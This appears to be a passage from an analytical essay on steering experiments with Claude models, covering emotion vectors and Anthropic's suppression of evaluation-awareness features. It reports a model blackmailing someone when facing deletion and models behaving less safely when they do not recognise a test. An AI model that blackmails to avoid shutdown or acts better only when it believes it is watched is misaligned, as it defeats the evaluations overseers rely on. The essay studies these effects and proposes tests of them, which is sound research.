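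The study doesn't address whether the "desperate" vector increases blackmail partly by making the emergency seem more real. If recognising a test prevents blackmail, the vector might increase it by weakening that recognition. One could test this by measuring the model's internal signs of recognising a test while adding the vector, then holding those signs at their unsteered values during steering to see how much of the increase in blackmail remains.

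### What the emotion vectors represent

The evidence that these vectors represent emotions is stronger than the evidence for what many other steering vectors represent. When the model completed "He feels", steering with an emotion's vector made the matching word more likely and other emotion words less likely. When a user asked "What just happened?", steering didn't make the model report events from the stories, so the vectors contain little information about the stories' plots.

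But the names of the emotion vectors may be too narrow. Under the logit lens, the "desperate" vector promotes tokens such as "urgent" and "bankrupt". It became active when the model noticed that it had used much of its token budget in a coding session, and when it urged a user to call a helpline. Urgency would explain these cases at least as well as desperation, and might also explain why a model seven minutes from deletion blackmails someone. A researcher could test this by comparing an urgent but hopeful situation with a hopeless one that has no deadline, and swapping the activations' component along the vector between them.

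The model also has more than one direction for each emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues made separate vectors for the current speaker's emotions and the other person's, and the two vectors for the same emotion were nearly perpendicular. Steering with the other-person vector for "afraid" made Claude offer reassurance, while steering with the speaker vector made Claude sound frightened. The story vectors resemble the speaker vectors, so the phrase "the model's representation of fear" describes at best one of several such representations.

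The researchers also looked for a lasting mood. They trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker felt, including emotions that the speaker hid or had no occasion to express. The probe was right in 39–83% of cases, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so the researchers did not accept it as evidence of a persistent emotional state. The story vectors instead track the emotion relevant to the words the model is about to write, whichever character feels it.

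### Steering against awareness of being tested

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the model's safety report, studies the model's recognition that it is being tested, which forced the blackmail study to use an older snapshot. Models rarely do anything harmful in runs where they say they are being tested. Evaluators could discard those runs, but this works only if a model always says when it recognises a test. Anthropic therefore asked whether unspoken recognition also affected behaviour, and how the model might behave without that recognition.

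It first compared the final model with a snapshot from early in the later stages of training, using a sparse autoencoder trained on a middle layer. On two sets of test scenarios, activation grew most in a feature for fake or suspicious content. On the blackmail scenarios, it grew most in a feature for machine-generated text, followed by a feature for discussions of rationalism and AI safety. On ordinary documents, feature activations hardly changed.

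For one of these sets, Anthropic measured only the prompts, so the growth can't come from the model's own remarks about being in a test. But those scenarios closely resemble ones from the model's training, and the model may partly have learned to recognise a familiar type of story. Whatever its cause, the growth is only a readout and doesn't show whether the information affected behaviour, so Anthropic used steering to test that.

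#### What changed when Anthropic suppressed it

Anthropic steered against several vectors related to evaluation awareness, which should make a scenario seem more real to the model. This sometimes increased misaligned behaviour, by an amount that varied with the scenario and the vector. The model mostly became more willing to help with harmful requests and to go along with scenarios that led it towards bad conduct, and it seldom pursued harmful goals of its own. According to *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, by the news outlet Transformer, the model also mentioned being tested much less often, so the steering affected at least the awareness it expressed.

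Even in the worst case, the steered model showed no more misaligned behaviour than Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4, and with most vectors it behaved better. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains only part of the new model's improvement on certain tests.

That share could be larger than it appears, because steering may leave some awareness in place, or smaller, because steering may also weaken the model's refusals in other ways. Random-vector controls would help estimate the size of this second effect. Anthropic expects that other Claude models are also somewhat sensitive to evaluation awareness, so a fair comparison between newer and older models requires suppressing it in all of them.

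The effect claim holds for the scenarios and vectors that changed behaviour. The natural-use claim is more plausible here than in the preference experiment, because the related features are already active on these scenarios without steering, and the intervention reduces an existing component instead of adding to it. But subtraction has the same weakness here as with "desperate", so replacing the component with its average value on real conversations would be a cleaner test.

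The representation claim is the weakest. A feature for "fake or suspicious content" could help a model recognise an artificial test, but it could equally help it recognise a dishonest user. Suppressing it might then make the model gullible, which would lead to much the same behaviour seen here: complying with harmful requests and going along with the scenario. One could test this with suspicious material unrelated to evaluation, such as a phishing email that a real user wants checked. If the same steering made Claude worse at spotting the fraud, the vector would represent more than awareness of being tested.

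Anthropic offers a different and fairly benign explanation, that recognising a test may make the model's ethical principles more salient. It found no sign that the model was trying to fool its evaluators, and no features for deception or secrecy among those that had changed in training, but it acknowledges that this search couldn't rule out such motives. It also expects awareness to matter less in more realistic tests. That prediction provides a check on the vectors. If the model already takes a scenario to be real, suppressing awareness should change little, so a large increase in misbehaviour would suggest that the steering has some other effect.

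#### Newer models

Later system cards describe a similar problem. In the Claude Mythos 5 card (June 2026), Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, which the model does not always put into words. In the Claude Sonnet 5 card, from the same month, it reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

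Those two findings are compatible. Anthropic could measure how much the model relies on the difference between tests and real conversations by pairing real conversations with tests that contain nearly the same request, then swapping the component of the activations that distinguishes them.
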